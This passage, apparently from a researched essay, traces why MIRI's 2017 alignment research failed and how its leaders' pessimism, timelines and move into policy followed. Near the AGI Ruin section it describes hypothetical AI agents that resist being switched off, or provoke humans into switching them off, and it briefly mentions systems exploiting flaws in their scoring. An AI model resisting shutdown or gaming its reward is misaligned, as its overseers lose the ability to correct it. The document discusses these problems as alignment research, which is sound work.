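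This distinction was easy to miss, because MIRI was known for its mathematics, most people had never seen any of the 2017 research, and Soares himself had described that research as continuous with agent foundations. On LessWrong, *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?* opens by saying that MIRI has apparently given up on its main approach to understanding agency, and asks readers for other ideas. The person asking had originally written "agent foundations", but changed the wording to avoid ambiguity and linked to a comment by Rob Bensinger of MIRI about its continuing work on that programme.

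MIRI had been running many smaller projects alongside the 2017 directions. Evan Hubinger, who had joined in 2019, spent much of 2020 on a survey of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI with machine learning, and on variations of debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. Bourgon warned that MIRI's public work was not representative of its research as a whole, since most of the other projects, like the 2017 directions, were private by default. Outsiders could therefore see only a small part of the work that was continuing.

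Bourgon wrote that MIRI's research leadership remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals it had seen, even after its own favoured idea had failed, and that MIRI's next directions were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. Hubinger's survey did not reflect any new enthusiasm among MIRI's leaders for machine-learning approaches.

This combination lowers a person's hope overall. If someone gives their own approach a 10% chance of solving alignment and everyone else's approaches another 5% between them, then cutting the first figure to 2% lowers their total from 15% to 7%, even without any news about AI. These percentages are invented, but MIRI likewise reported in 2020 that it had lost confidence in its own research and gained none in anyone else's. Before the setback, it already had a low opinion of most approaches to alignment, with its own as the main exception.

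### Staff, plans and money

Some of the staff who had worked on the 2017 directions were leaving. Bourgon gave no names or numbers, and said only that MIRI was moving away from research that particularly suited these people. That description would fit the engineers MIRI had recruited for the project since 2017, though this is a guess. Others stayed to attempt the rescue or went on to different experiments. Bourgon did not repeat the previous year's plan to add about ten researchers by the end of 2021.

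MIRI had not decided what to do next and named three possibilities, which it could combine. It might house researchers who pursued different approaches and exchanged ideas, since it was now less sure which approach was best. It might commit to a completely new approach, if it found one it believed in. Or it might carry theories and insights from the 2017 research into later work in another form. The first option was quite a change for an institute that had put most of its growth into one research programme. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI helped set up a shared workspace for other organisations concerned with AI risk, such as Redwood Research, but it did not settle on a new main line of technical research.

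Lack of money did not end the project. MIRI expected to have spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above its central forecast of $6.8 million, mostly because of the cost of relocating staff and taking precautions against COVID-19. It forecast spending between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, so it was not planning drastic cuts. It had received about $6.4 million during 2020, roughly $1 million less than its expected spending. Of this, $4.38 million came from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. The fund's contribution appears to include a new award of $563,000 that Bourgon announced in the same post.

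More than two thirds of that support came from Open Philanthropy. Smaller donors were already giving less before the setback. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), the previous winter's campaign had raised $601,120 of its $1 million goal, compared with $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. MIRI suggested several possible reasons, including lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in American tax law. Several donors had also told MIRI that its secrecy was a problem, either because they disagreed with the policy or because they could not compare MIRI with other charities without more published research.

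MIRI held no formal fundraiser in December 2020. Bourgon explained that the research programme was in transition, that support had been strong, and that MIRI would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. In 2024 MIRI intended to hold its first formal fundraiser since 2019, but found that it still had reserves for just over two years (MIRI 2024).

### No mention of language models

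Bourgon's post does not mention GPT-3, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier, or any other language model. It has several paragraphs on the pandemic, the pleasures of living near other researchers, and whether MIRI should leave the San Francisco Bay Area. Soares's statement mentions gradient descent only as the method his project was meant to avoid. The closest thing to a remark about the pace of AI is his phrase "how far off AGI may be", and he did not say whether his estimate had changed during the year.

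The newsletters that followed are similar. At the end of December, MIRI described AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a very large advance, but in a list of news items separate from its own research. In its March 2021 newsletter, MIRI (2021) reported that OpenAI had used GPT-3 in the image generator DALL-E, and recommended a talk in which the AI researcher Connor Leahy argued that "GPT-3 is our last warning shot" for coordinating on alignment. It added that its staff did not necessarily agree, and that Yudkowsky would certainly object to calling anything a fire alarm for AGI, meaning an event that makes it clear to everyone that it is time to act. MIRI did not connect GPT-3 with the end of the 2017 research in that newsletter.

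This omission is only weak evidence that language models played no part. The post was a yearly report for supporters, MIRI tended to keep its reasoning private, and Soares might have shortened his timelines without thinking it worth explaining why. But he was giving reasons for a major decision, and one was a shortage of time, which would have been an obvious place to mention GPT-3 if it had been prominent in his thinking.

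### Reactions

Few people responded in public. In a list of LessWrong posts from that week, the link to MIRI's update has 77 points and no comments. A technical report about a problem with AI debate, posted the same day by Beth Barnes of OpenAI, has 135 points and 24 comments. Posting two days before Christmas probably reduced the response to both. Barnes's readers could also examine her argument, while MIRI's had only a few paragraphs about research they had never seen.

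Jack Clark (2020) gave the fullest response in the following days, in issue 229 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*. He recalled that MIRI's nondisclosure policy had provoked strong feelings among people who favoured open publication, and thought MIRI deserved credit for disclosing that some of its private projects had not worked out. "A signal is better than no signal at all," he wrote. He also suggested that MIRI could now publish the failed approaches so that other researchers would not repeat them.

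Clark called the news "negative results", and in January MIRI used almost the same phrase when it told its readers about his article. The term is a little too definite. A negative result normally shows that a particular thing does not work, but Soares could not say whether the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the subject was to blame, so he had not shown that the approach could not work. Publishing the research might have helped other people find out. But MIRI had kept it private partly for fear that its ideas would speed up AI, which they might do even if they failed to make it safe.

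## How MIRI's leaders tied their pessimism to the failed research

When MIRI published its December 2020 update, Soares and Yudkowsky were looking for a new plan. Nine months later, Yudkowsky still had none he could recommend. In early September 2021, he answered questions about AGI in an online chat with invited, mostly anonymous participants, and MIRI posted the transcript in November. When one participant asked how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could dictate their work, Yudkowsky wrote that the first reply that came to mind was "I don't know". He considered the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone".

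When MIRI later summarised this discussion, it said he was pessimistic because he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment and because he had no research ideas that seemed likely to change that. The summary does not mention language models, although the transcript has passages on GPT-3 and how far existing methods could scale.

Another participant asked whether the outlook was grim mainly for technical reasons or because AI developers would fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky answered that the difficulties were technical. He expected the first group able to build AGI to have a lead of between three months and two years. In that time it would have to align a system powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, and he thought this was too hard to do so quickly. Laboratories might gain some time by cooperating or by keeping their work secret, but he did not think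 that would save anyone without progress on alignment. He asked what others were supposed to do about alignment research "when I'm not sure what to try there myself".

Yudkowsky had little hope for other people's work. He thought Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was at least trying to have foundational ideas, but that they were all wrong. He expected Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, to get "far too little done far too late". Most of the rest seemed to him fake, pointless or predictable. He gave MIRI's own research one sentence, saying that people there had come up with useful notions "here and there". His example was Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers. These systems pick at random from the better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, which may score well only because it exploits a flaw in the scoring.

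Yudkowsky did not mention the 2017 research directions. But he had stopped putting his main effort into them less than a year earlier, so their failure is an obvious reason he had nothing to suggest.

Yudkowsky came closest to the subject of that research in an exchange with Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who wanted computers to run AI software only after checking a proof that it would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky replied that a proof about a neural network's arithmetic would not establish what the network was trying to do in the world. Even if an unexpected innovation replaced the network's numbers with "more strongly typed" representations, a machine would still have learned them automatically, so they would come without explanations and match human concepts poorly. Getting even that far, he wrote, would require a "major total shift" in machine learning.

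In 2018 MIRI had been looking for a shift of roughly this kind, using type theory among other tools. By 2021 Yudkowsky was not counting on such a shift and doubted that it would be enough. The failed research may have led him to that doubt, or he may have had it all along.

He did have what he called "a few stupid ideas" to investigate using machine learning. He evidently still favored secrecy after MIRI's own private research had failed, because he wanted to try these ideas in a fairly large project, staffed by people he trusted, that would publish nothing. He knew of no such project. He also wished that DeepMind would let its researchers earn promotion for results they kept private.

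### From Bensinger's list to *AGI Ruin*

Some readers took the transcript to mean that the situation was hopeless. In December 2021 Bensinger answered them in *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment*, which includes his 2018 list of reasons for hope. One reason was that alignment is just a technical problem. Another was that people had not tried very hard to find approaches unlike MIRI's. But he said he would now drop the item "Nate and Eliezer feel pretty good about MIRI's current research".

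This small remark is good evidence because it compares the same person's reasons at two dates. In 2018 a MIRI employee counted his leaders' confidence in their research as grounds for optimism about AI, and three years later he could not. One can understand the change without knowing about language models, though those models could have been part of why Soares and Yudkowsky lost that confidence.

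On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post whose title announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He conceded that MIRI had not solved alignment, but said it at least knew that. He thought humanity was very unlikely to survive, and suggested that people try to improve its chances, even slightly, and think of each improvement as helping humanity die with more dignity.

Yudkowsky measured dignity in log odds, a scale on which people can accomplish something even if they expect to lose. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. Going from a 50% chance to 67% roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 0.1% to 0.2%. In a passage quoted in Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Yudkowsky credits one bit to a project that doubles the chance of survival "from approximately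 0% to still approximately 0%".

Because of the date, readers could not tell how much of this he meant. Bensinger replied that, as far as he knew, only the title and one of the answers were jokes, and Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed his comment. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response on LessWrong, describes Yudkowsky's first claim as the view that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work.

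Bensinger also guessed that Yudkowsky had written the post because he and Soares had grown gradually gloomier over the years, were less sure which actions would help most, and therefore put more value on candid discussion. One would expect people who had lost their main project to be less sure what to do, but the gradual change in mood fits less well with a single setback.

Bensinger recalled a Financial Times report that in 2014 Soares gave only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares's estimate rose to at least 10% for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. It fell again when the political situation got worse and he decided that some of the people he had met there were less capable than he had thought. Neither change was due to MIRI's research results, and Soares was already pessimistic before the 2017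 project, so his pessimism did not depend on its failure.

The setback did not make everyone at MIRI nearly certain of disaster. In a survey Bensinger ran about a year before his comment, and so within months of the December 2020 update, five MIRI researchers put the chance of AI going disastrously wrong at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Bensinger pointed out that five answers may not represent the whole staff.

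In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone. He had tried several times to write a well-organised version and failed. He released what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants" because it seemed slightly more dignified than publishing nothing.

One item concerns MIRI's own failure to describe mathematically an agent that would let people switch it off but would not try to get itself switched off. An agent can rarely achieve a goal once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist being switched off. If its designers compensate by rewarding it for being off, they may give it a reason to provoke people into pressing the switch.

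That problem is older than the 2017 directions. MIRI had worked on it publicly as part of its mathematical research, with little progress by its own ratings. Yudkowsky also complained in *AGI Ruin* that nobody had a workable plan, which was truer of MIRI after 2020 than before. But most of his arguments in the essay are about how powerful AI systems would behave, and they don't depend on how the 2017 research turned out. The September discussion is stronger evidence than *AGI Ruin* that the setback caused his pessimism.

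Bensinger made the link most directly in another LessWrong comment in 2022, where he described Soares and Yudkowsky as discouraged. He wrote that they felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to spend their own time on or to make MIRI's main focus. When a reader expressed surprise, Bensinger explained that some MIRI researchers were still working on the older programmes and getting results. But given how soon Soares and Yudkowsky expected AGI, he said, the results were coming too slowly for them to think MIRI's research was likely to be what saved humanity.

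Neither man had reviewed this comment, and Bensinger warned that he might be getting their views wrong. But he worked with both of them, and his description matches Soares's statement of December 2020, so it is reasonable to trust him on the main point, that they felt their research had failed and had nothing to replace it. Like Soares's statement, however, Bensinger's explanation does not rule out that advances in AI influenced their verdict.

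### How losing a plan lowers hope

How much hope someone loses when a plan fails depends on what else they have to fall back on. The imaginary person from the earlier example went from 15% to 7% when their own approach failed. Someone who gave that approach the same 10%, but gave the others 30% instead of 5%, would go from 40% to 32%. In Yudkowsky's log odds, the first person loses about 1.2 bits and the second about 0.5.

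MIRI's leaders were much more like the first person, and a year after the setback they still had little hope for the main alternative, aligning neural networks. Bensinger told a reader in December 2021, who thought MIRI had bet against neural networks and lost, that MIRI was as pessimistic as ever about humanity's ability to align them.

The size of the effect also depends on how much hope there was before the setback. Soares had been hopeful about the research in 2018, but solving the research problem was only one of several things that had to go right. If he still put the overall chance of success at around 5%, as he had in 2014, the setback could have lowered it by at most about five percentage points. That would be a small change in the forecast, but it could have removed most of his hope, which would matter a lot to someone deciding what to work on.

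### Time to write

The setback also gave MIRI's leaders more time to explain their views. In 2018 Soares had said that MIRI would concentrate on research and leave persuasion to others. In 2022 Bensinger wrote that MIRI was making an effort to share its views, and gave several reasons. One was that Soares and Yudkowsky now had fewer other valuable uses for their time, since they were no longer focusing on alignment research themselves. Another was that MIRI had become less sure which direct action was best, and thought humanity's chances would improve if more people talked frankly and thought clearly about the problem.

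One result was the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, in which Yudkowsky, Soares and others debated with outside researchers, including Richard Ngo, Christiano and Rohin Shah, from September to December about how hard alignment is and how suddenly AGI might arrive. MIRI published the transcripts, which it called "deliberately highly unedited and raw". In 2022 it also released, with little editing, a draft Yudkowsky had written in 2017 on what an AGI project would need to operate responsibly. Staff had wanted to publish the draft for years but had never produced a revision they were happy with. MIRI marked it throughout as a 2017 document.

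MIRI's views may have changed less than its run of long, gloomy posts in 2021 and 2022 suggested. Some of the views were years old, and MIRI published them then partly because the people who held them had stopped doing other work. An outsider who had read little from the institute since it stopped publishing most of its research could easily conclude that its leaders had suddenly despaired, when part of the change was an increase in writing.

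### The turn to policy

In MIRI's January 2024 account of 2021–2022, Malo Bourgon, who had announced the previous October that he was now chief executive, began with Soares's statement that the research had largely failed. MIRI then spent two years looking for better plans, talking with other people who worked on the risk, and writing up its background views. MIRI said it considered the situation dire mainly because humanity understood far less about how to align smarter-than-human systems than the task would probably require. It said that little progress had been made, "including at MIRI".

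This supports the view that disappointing research, as well as the speed of AI, contributed to the pessimism. However, it is a verdict on the whole field, and MIRI counted its own failure as one part of the field's.

MIRI did not turn to campaigning as soon as it lost its research plan. In the September 2021 discussion, a participant asked whether it would help to slow AGI research by making the public afraid of it. Yudkowsky replied that this might gain a few months or two years, and asked what the delay would be for "if we all die at the end". He also worried that officials would use public fear as an argument for building their own AGI first. His answer makes sense for someone who had just lost his main project, because a delay is most useful to people with research to finish.

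Until 2023, MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. In January 2024 it said it had changed its mind because its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time had declined further, and because its attempts to reach the public had gone better than expected. It also said that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than expected and made them more pessimistic.

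The other developments concerned the public response. Yudkowsky had given an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023, and his March article for TIME had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The US Senate had invited Bourgon to one of its forums on AI, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

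In his written statement to the forum, Bourgon used MIRI's research record to argue for regulation. He wrote that after more than a decade of work on alignment, MIRI judged it a surprisingly difficult problem that "humanity is nowhere near solving". He still hoped it was solvable in principle, but thought solving it might take several generations.

MIRI's new first objective was to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Communications served that aim, and research would probably rank below both. MIRI later described its communications objective more bluntly as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

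By then Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They thought people should first use a delay to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to their smarter successors. In December 2020 the two men had still been looking for plans of their own that might work, so they had since lost a good deal more hope in alignment research.

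In a footnote to the same account, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. She accepted that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the longer term. She wanted MIRI to have more staff for empirical work and to make technical arguments to government advisers and decision-makers at AI laboratories.

MIRI was free to change course in 2023 partly because the failed research had left it with no main research programme to give up. But it had been in that position for over two years without turning to policy, and the public reaction after OpenAI released ChatGPT seems to have been the deciding factor.

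MIRI has since become mainly a campaigning and policy organisation. It writes on its "About" page that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller. The same year, MIRI's technical governance team drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. In 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and compiled a memo of statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in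 China showing interest in global AI governance.

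## How far advances in AI caused the same pessimism

The failure of their research plan is one explanation for the pessimism Soares and Yudkowsky expressed in 2021 and 2022. A rival explanation is that AI was advancing faster, and by simpler means, than they had expected. On this account, the failed research mattered only because so little time seemed to be left.

Much of the support for this explanation comes from Yudkowsky himself. In the September 2021 discussion, a participant asked how likely AI was to jump quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky answered by referring to his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which he had argued that an AI could race ahead by improving its own design, while Hanson had expected much more gradual progress. Yudkowsky thought events since then had favoured a position even further from Hanson's than his own. He wrote that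 it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and how fast such systems improved with more computing power. He thought one possible consolation was that AI might now spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, but he doubted that this would help.

Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo much the same in one of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, saying he had "shifted a lot" over AlphaZero and the rise of deep learning generally. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program from 2017 that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Yudkowsky thought he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was the most interesting way for AI to gain ability quickly, and had missed the more boring possibility that people could make progress on a problem by using ten thousand of Google's AI chips.

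Simplicity was bad news for alignment partly because engineers could make large networks trained by gradient descent more capable without understanding them much better. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), recall that in 2003 neural networks did not work and nothing else worked very well either. It was reasonable to guess then that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, in which case anyone who built AGI would already know a lot about how it worked. With large networks, alignment researchers would have to supply that understanding themselves, and in less time. A simple recipe is also easier to copy. In the September discussion, Yudkowsky imagined AGI spreading within a few years from DeepMind to other laboratories, to intelligence agencies with stolen code, and to hobbyists.

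Advances in AI may also have made the 2017 project less promising, regardless of its results. MIRI had accepted that its alternative to gradient descent could be less efficient, but developers would presumably have ignored it if it fell too far behind, and each success of gradient descent widened the gap. Nobody at MIRI gave this as a reason for stopping, though it follows fairly directly from the strategy.

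### Two kinds of independence

The claim that the setback made MIRI pessimistic "independently" of AI progress could mean two things. One is that the pessimism would have grown even if language models had not advanced (causal independence). The other is that the setback is a reason for pessimism that does not rest on observations of AI progress (evidential independence).

Whether news about AI caused the pessimism at MIRI is a separate question from whether the state of its research justified it. The news could have pushed MIRI's leaders to take a harder look at their research, and the research could still have been in bad shape. Similarly, if burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm and a worried family calls an electrician, who finds dangerous wiring, the family has good reason to worry even though there was no fire.

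The definition of causal independence refers to language models rather than AI in general, so it doesn't cover AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AI progress may therefore have contributed a lot to MIRI's pessimism while GPT-3 contributed very little, and much of the evidence fits that combination.

### The deadline in numbers

The best documentary evidence for the rival account is the admission of December 2020, in which Soares told MIRI's readers that the work was going too slowly "given our sense of how far off AGI may be". An invented example can help show what might have led him to that judgement.

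Suppose AGI is expected in 2045, and the research needs 100 units of work, of which MIRI completes 5 a year from 2020. The research will finish in 2040, in time for AGI. If an impressive new system then convinces everyone that AGI will arrive in 2035, they will expect the research to be five years late, although its pace hasn't changed. The research can also fall behind without any news about AI. If AGI is still expected in 2045 but the researchers discover that they complete only 3 units a year, they will need a little over 33 years and finish in 2053, eight years late.

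Two smaller changes can also combine to make the research late. If AGI arrives in 2041 instead of 2045, the original programme still finishes a year early. If the pace drops only to 4.5 units a year, the work finishes in 2042, three years before 2045. But if both happen, the research is a year late, and it makes little sense to ask which change caused it. MIRI may well have been in a position like this.

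MIRI reported the drop in pace much more clearly than the other change. It was hopeful about the research in November 2018 but disappointed by December 2019, when MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that the year's progress had been "slower than expected". This was before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-2 already existed, but Soares was comparing the research with his own earlier hopes for it and did not mention the progress of AI.

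MIRI had already announced its change in timelines in April 2017, when it was just starting on the new directions, so the people who wrote the hopeful reports of 2018 had already accepted a shorter deadline. Soares was hopeful in 2018 despite that deadline, so the deadline alone cannot explain why he had lost hope by 2020. The reported change between those dates is that the research went badly.

The deadline is still relevant. In September 2021, Yudkowsky compared the alignment knowledge that people would gain in some number of years at the current rate with the AGI that would exist by then, and concluded that everyone would die. When a participant defended work on small problems, Yudkowsky replied that the two of them probably valued such work equally over decades. He suspected that the participant expected AGI later and thought alignment was easier.

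Bensinger commented in 2022 that results were coming too slowly for the timelines Soares and Yudkowsky expected. This is good evidence that their expectations about AI were a factor in the decision. It doesn't show whether the timelines or the pace of results had changed, because he could have written the same thing in either case.

MIRI's timelines might also have shortened during 2020 without anyone announcing it. They did shorten at some point between 2017 and 2023. In 2017 the staff's combined estimate gave a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, and it reported the results the following January. The median estimate was nine years until AGI, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, though a majority answered under ten and one person answered 52. But the research team had changed since 2020 and the poll came after GPT-4, so it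 is weak evidence of what anyone there thought in December 2020.

### AlphaGo came first

According to Soares and Bensinger, Soares and Yudkowsky revised their expectations more sharply than many people around them in 2015 and 2016, after AlphaGo. Soares also thought that GPT and PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022, had surprised him less than they had surprised various outspoken people in the same circles. He wrote that each advance since 2016 had mostly moved other people towards the position he already held.

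Soares accepted as fair the criticism that MIRI's staff had been slow to realise how far deep learning might go, and credited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, with better early predictions. He recalled that at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 he had given deep learning a 10% to 40% chance of leading all the way to AGI. By 2022 he thought it fairly likely, but not certain, that something like deep learning would do so.

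These recollections need some discounting because Soares was defending MIRI's forecasting record. He warned readers that the tone felt defensive and expected some of them to suspect revisionism. One reader objected to a different part of the history, in which Soares and Bensinger had presented self-improving AI mainly as an argument MIRI used against people who thought AI could never get far past humans. The reader pointed out that MIRI had once intended to build such an AI itself.

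A MIRI post from April 2017 supports Soares's memory of AlphaGo's effect, listing it among the reasons for shorter timelines. MIRI was already acting on the change, for instance by paying more attention to its relationships with existing laboratories, since an earlier AGI would leave less time for important new ones to appear. The only evidence that GPT surprised Soares less than it surprised others is his own statement.

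### What GPT-3 changed

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their debate, Ngo asked how far GPT-3's abilities counted in favour of Paul Christiano's more gradual picture of AI progress. Yudkowsky called them "some evidence" for a related view that he attributed to Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. He thought Amodei deserved credit for having made something like a prediction in advance. But GPT-3 had not persuaded him that a network of the same design would match a human if it had 300 trillion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion samples. Such a network would have about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

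Yudkowsky did not think much of GPT-3's intelligence either, and described what it did as "a subhumanly shallow kind of thinking". When Ngo suggested comparing it with a person at the tenth percentile of human intelligence, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 fell far short of such a person. Ngo then imagined a successor that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky replied that it could do so without being able to do science if it was reusing points it had read on the internet.

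Yudkowsky had gone further in the September discussion. When a participant said that GPT would not kill everyone if someone turned it up, he replied that AlphaZero, MuZero and probably AlphaFold 2 improved with more computing power. He said he expected AGI to look more like MuZero precisely because GPT-3 "doesn't scale". MuZero is a DeepMind program that learns for itself how a game behaves and then searches ahead through possible moves.

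This is a puzzling claim about GPT-3, which was famous for showing that scale worked. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, points out that it was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, without the diminishing returns many people had expected. Yudkowsky probably meant only that a trained GPT-3 could not make much use of extra computing power while it was running. MuZero can search further ahead if it has more time, whereas GPT-3 did a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produced. Yudkowsky's exchange with Ngo supports this reading. Ngo mentioned how hard it was to use more computing power on neural networks at runtime, and Yudkowsky replied that designs with this weakness would probably need replacing before anyone reached general intelligence.

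Late in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. They discussed an estimate that an efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames to do as well. Yudkowsky considered the result important because it concerned what he called "the central contemporary model for approaching AGI". Christiano thought learning Atari games so quickly had tiny economic relevance, and that a fourfold gain was not shocking in an area that had been improving at roughly that rate.

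More than a year after GPT-3 appeared, Yudkowsky associated AGI most closely with research on game-playing systems. He was already describing the situation as "incredibly grim", and he doubted that larger versions of GPT would reach AGI. This is the best evidence that his pessimism arose independently of GPT-3, since it would be strange if a system he rated so low had been the main source of his despair.

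GPT-3 could still have contributed indirectly, by shortening timelines. At the start of Yudkowsky's transcript, Soares gave an 85% chance of AGI by 2070. He noted that fifteen years earlier people had called AGI distant because computers could not recognise images, play Go or StarCraft, help programmers, or solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Computers had since learned to do nearly all of these things. Language models brought the progress on pronouns and programming, but not the rest. Soares added that he would not be especially shocked to learn that some group was on the brink of AGI. He did not say how much of this he had come to believe since 2018.

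GPT-3 may also have contributed. It came out between December 2019, when Soares expected exciting results "reasonably soon", and a year later, when he had given up on the project. He blamed another disappointing year of research. AlphaFold 2 impressed Yudkowsky more than GPT-3 did, but DeepMind announced its results only three weeks before MIRI's update, probably too late to have influenced the decision. GPT-3 looks like a minor cause at most, but AI progress since AlphaGo had already convinced MIRI that it had too little time for slow research.

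### Language models after 2022

Yudkowsky's expectation about MuZero has not held up well, since the leading AI systems of 2026 grew out of language models. Christiano's prediction has held up better. He expected that the approach that led to AI capable of transforming the world would come from the mainstream and have far more work behind it than language modelling had in 2021.

Yudkowsky was partly right about what GPT-3 lacked. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for success, as MuZero was. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* lists this training among the drivers of current progress, along with larger networks, better algorithms and better data. The resulting models can also work through a hard problem at length before they answer, so they do benefit from extra computing power at runtime. Developers added these missing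 features to language models instead of starting again from game-playing programs.

Progress in language models could still make Yudkowsky more pessimistic, because he had expected less of them. In an interview in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, he said that it was in some ways a bit beyond where he had thought this kind of system would go. In January 2024, MIRI described GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as "a further pessimistic update for some of us". Those staff members found it more plausible than before that people would need few or no new algorithmic ideas to build an AGI able to destroy the world.

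MIRI added that it already had short timelines. Language models made some of its staff more pessimistic, but the models it named were released in late 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, almost six months after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*. These reactions help explain why MIRI put policy ahead of research in 2023, but not what its leaders had written earlier.

### Counting the same news twice

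Whether the setback is evidence independent of advances in AI matters to anyone deciding how worried to be, regardless of how MIRI's leaders saw it. Part of the setback clearly is independent evidence. A well-funded group worked for more than three years on an alternative to gradient descent and achieved much less than it had hoped. Someone who had never heard of AlphaGo or GPT-3 could learn this and reasonably conclude that the problem was harder than it had looked.

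The decision to stop is different, because Soares had already taken his timelines into account when he made it. If both large changes happen in the invented example, the pace drops to 3 units a year, AGI moves to 2035, and the research goes from being five years early to being 18 years late. About 13 of those 23 lost years come from the research and 10 from the news about AI. An outsider who is already more worried because of that news counts the 10 years twice if they treat MIRI's loss of hope as an entirely separate reason to worry.

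To avoid this, the outsider would need to know how fast the research was going and how much was left, and Soares gave no figures for either. His December 2019 report is easier to use because he compared the work with his own earlier expectations rather than with a date for AGI. It is also much milder evidence, since he still thought then that the research was on a productive track.

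## What the failure shows about the difficulty of alignment

Even apart from the news about AI, people disagree about what an outsider should learn from the failure of the 2017 project. Some see it as strong evidence that alignment is hard, while others think it mostly reveals weaknesses in MIRI's methods. The project may also have been a long shot that would probably have failed even if alignment were fairly easy, in which case its failure is only weak evidence about how hard alignment is.

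### MIRI's record as evidence that alignment is hard

In early 2023 a LessWrong commenter tried to explain Yudkowsky's pessimism to readers who found it baffling. The commenter listed several problems that alignment seemed to require solving, including how to reason under uncertainty, how to represent human values, and how an AI that modifies itself can keep its original values. MIRI had worked extensively on these problems and had not solved them. The commenter called this "concrete data on the difficulty" and took it as strong evidence that alignment is hard.

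A record of real attempts is useful because most arguments about alignment concern machines that nobody has built. MIRI's leaders also had strong reasons to want their research to succeed, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated its failure. Bourgon relied on this record in his statement to the Senate forum.

The commenter's list fits Agent Foundations better than the 2017 directions, though, and MIRI had made real progress on one of the items, since logical induction is a theory of reasoning under uncertainty. The 2017 project was one more attempt, with more money and more engineers. Its failure is evidence that alignment is hard only to the extent that MIRI would have succeeded at an easier problem, which its critics doubt.

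### Shimi's complaint

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, made the criticism most harshly. Hubinger had begun mentoring him in 2020, according to MIRI's December update that year. When MIRI published Yudkowsky's "incredibly grim" discussion in November 2021, Shimi posted a long comment that he called a rant. He complained that some of the first and brightest people to think about alignment had worked on whatever problems fascinated them. When they realised they were getting nowhere, he wrote, they did less to change their approach than to "declare everyone was still full of it".

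Shimi thought MIRI had become too attached to one way of framing the problem, because it had kept that framing while deep learning improved greatly. He wanted its leading researchers to try aligning neural networks. He also worried about newcomers, and had mentored three people who wrongly believed they needed advanced mathematics to contribute.

He compared MIRI to imaginary founders of cancer research who decide that experiments on cells can never lead to a cure. They insist on an extremely abstract mathematical theory of the disease, find it too hard to develop, and announce that nobody can cure cancer. Another commenter preferred a comparison with someone who worries about ageing. Other people who say they share the worry propose treating cancer with radiotherapy. The treatments may well work, but the patients will still die of old age. On this view, Yudkowsky was objecting that the popular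 research did not address the central problem, and his objection could be true however badly his own research had gone.

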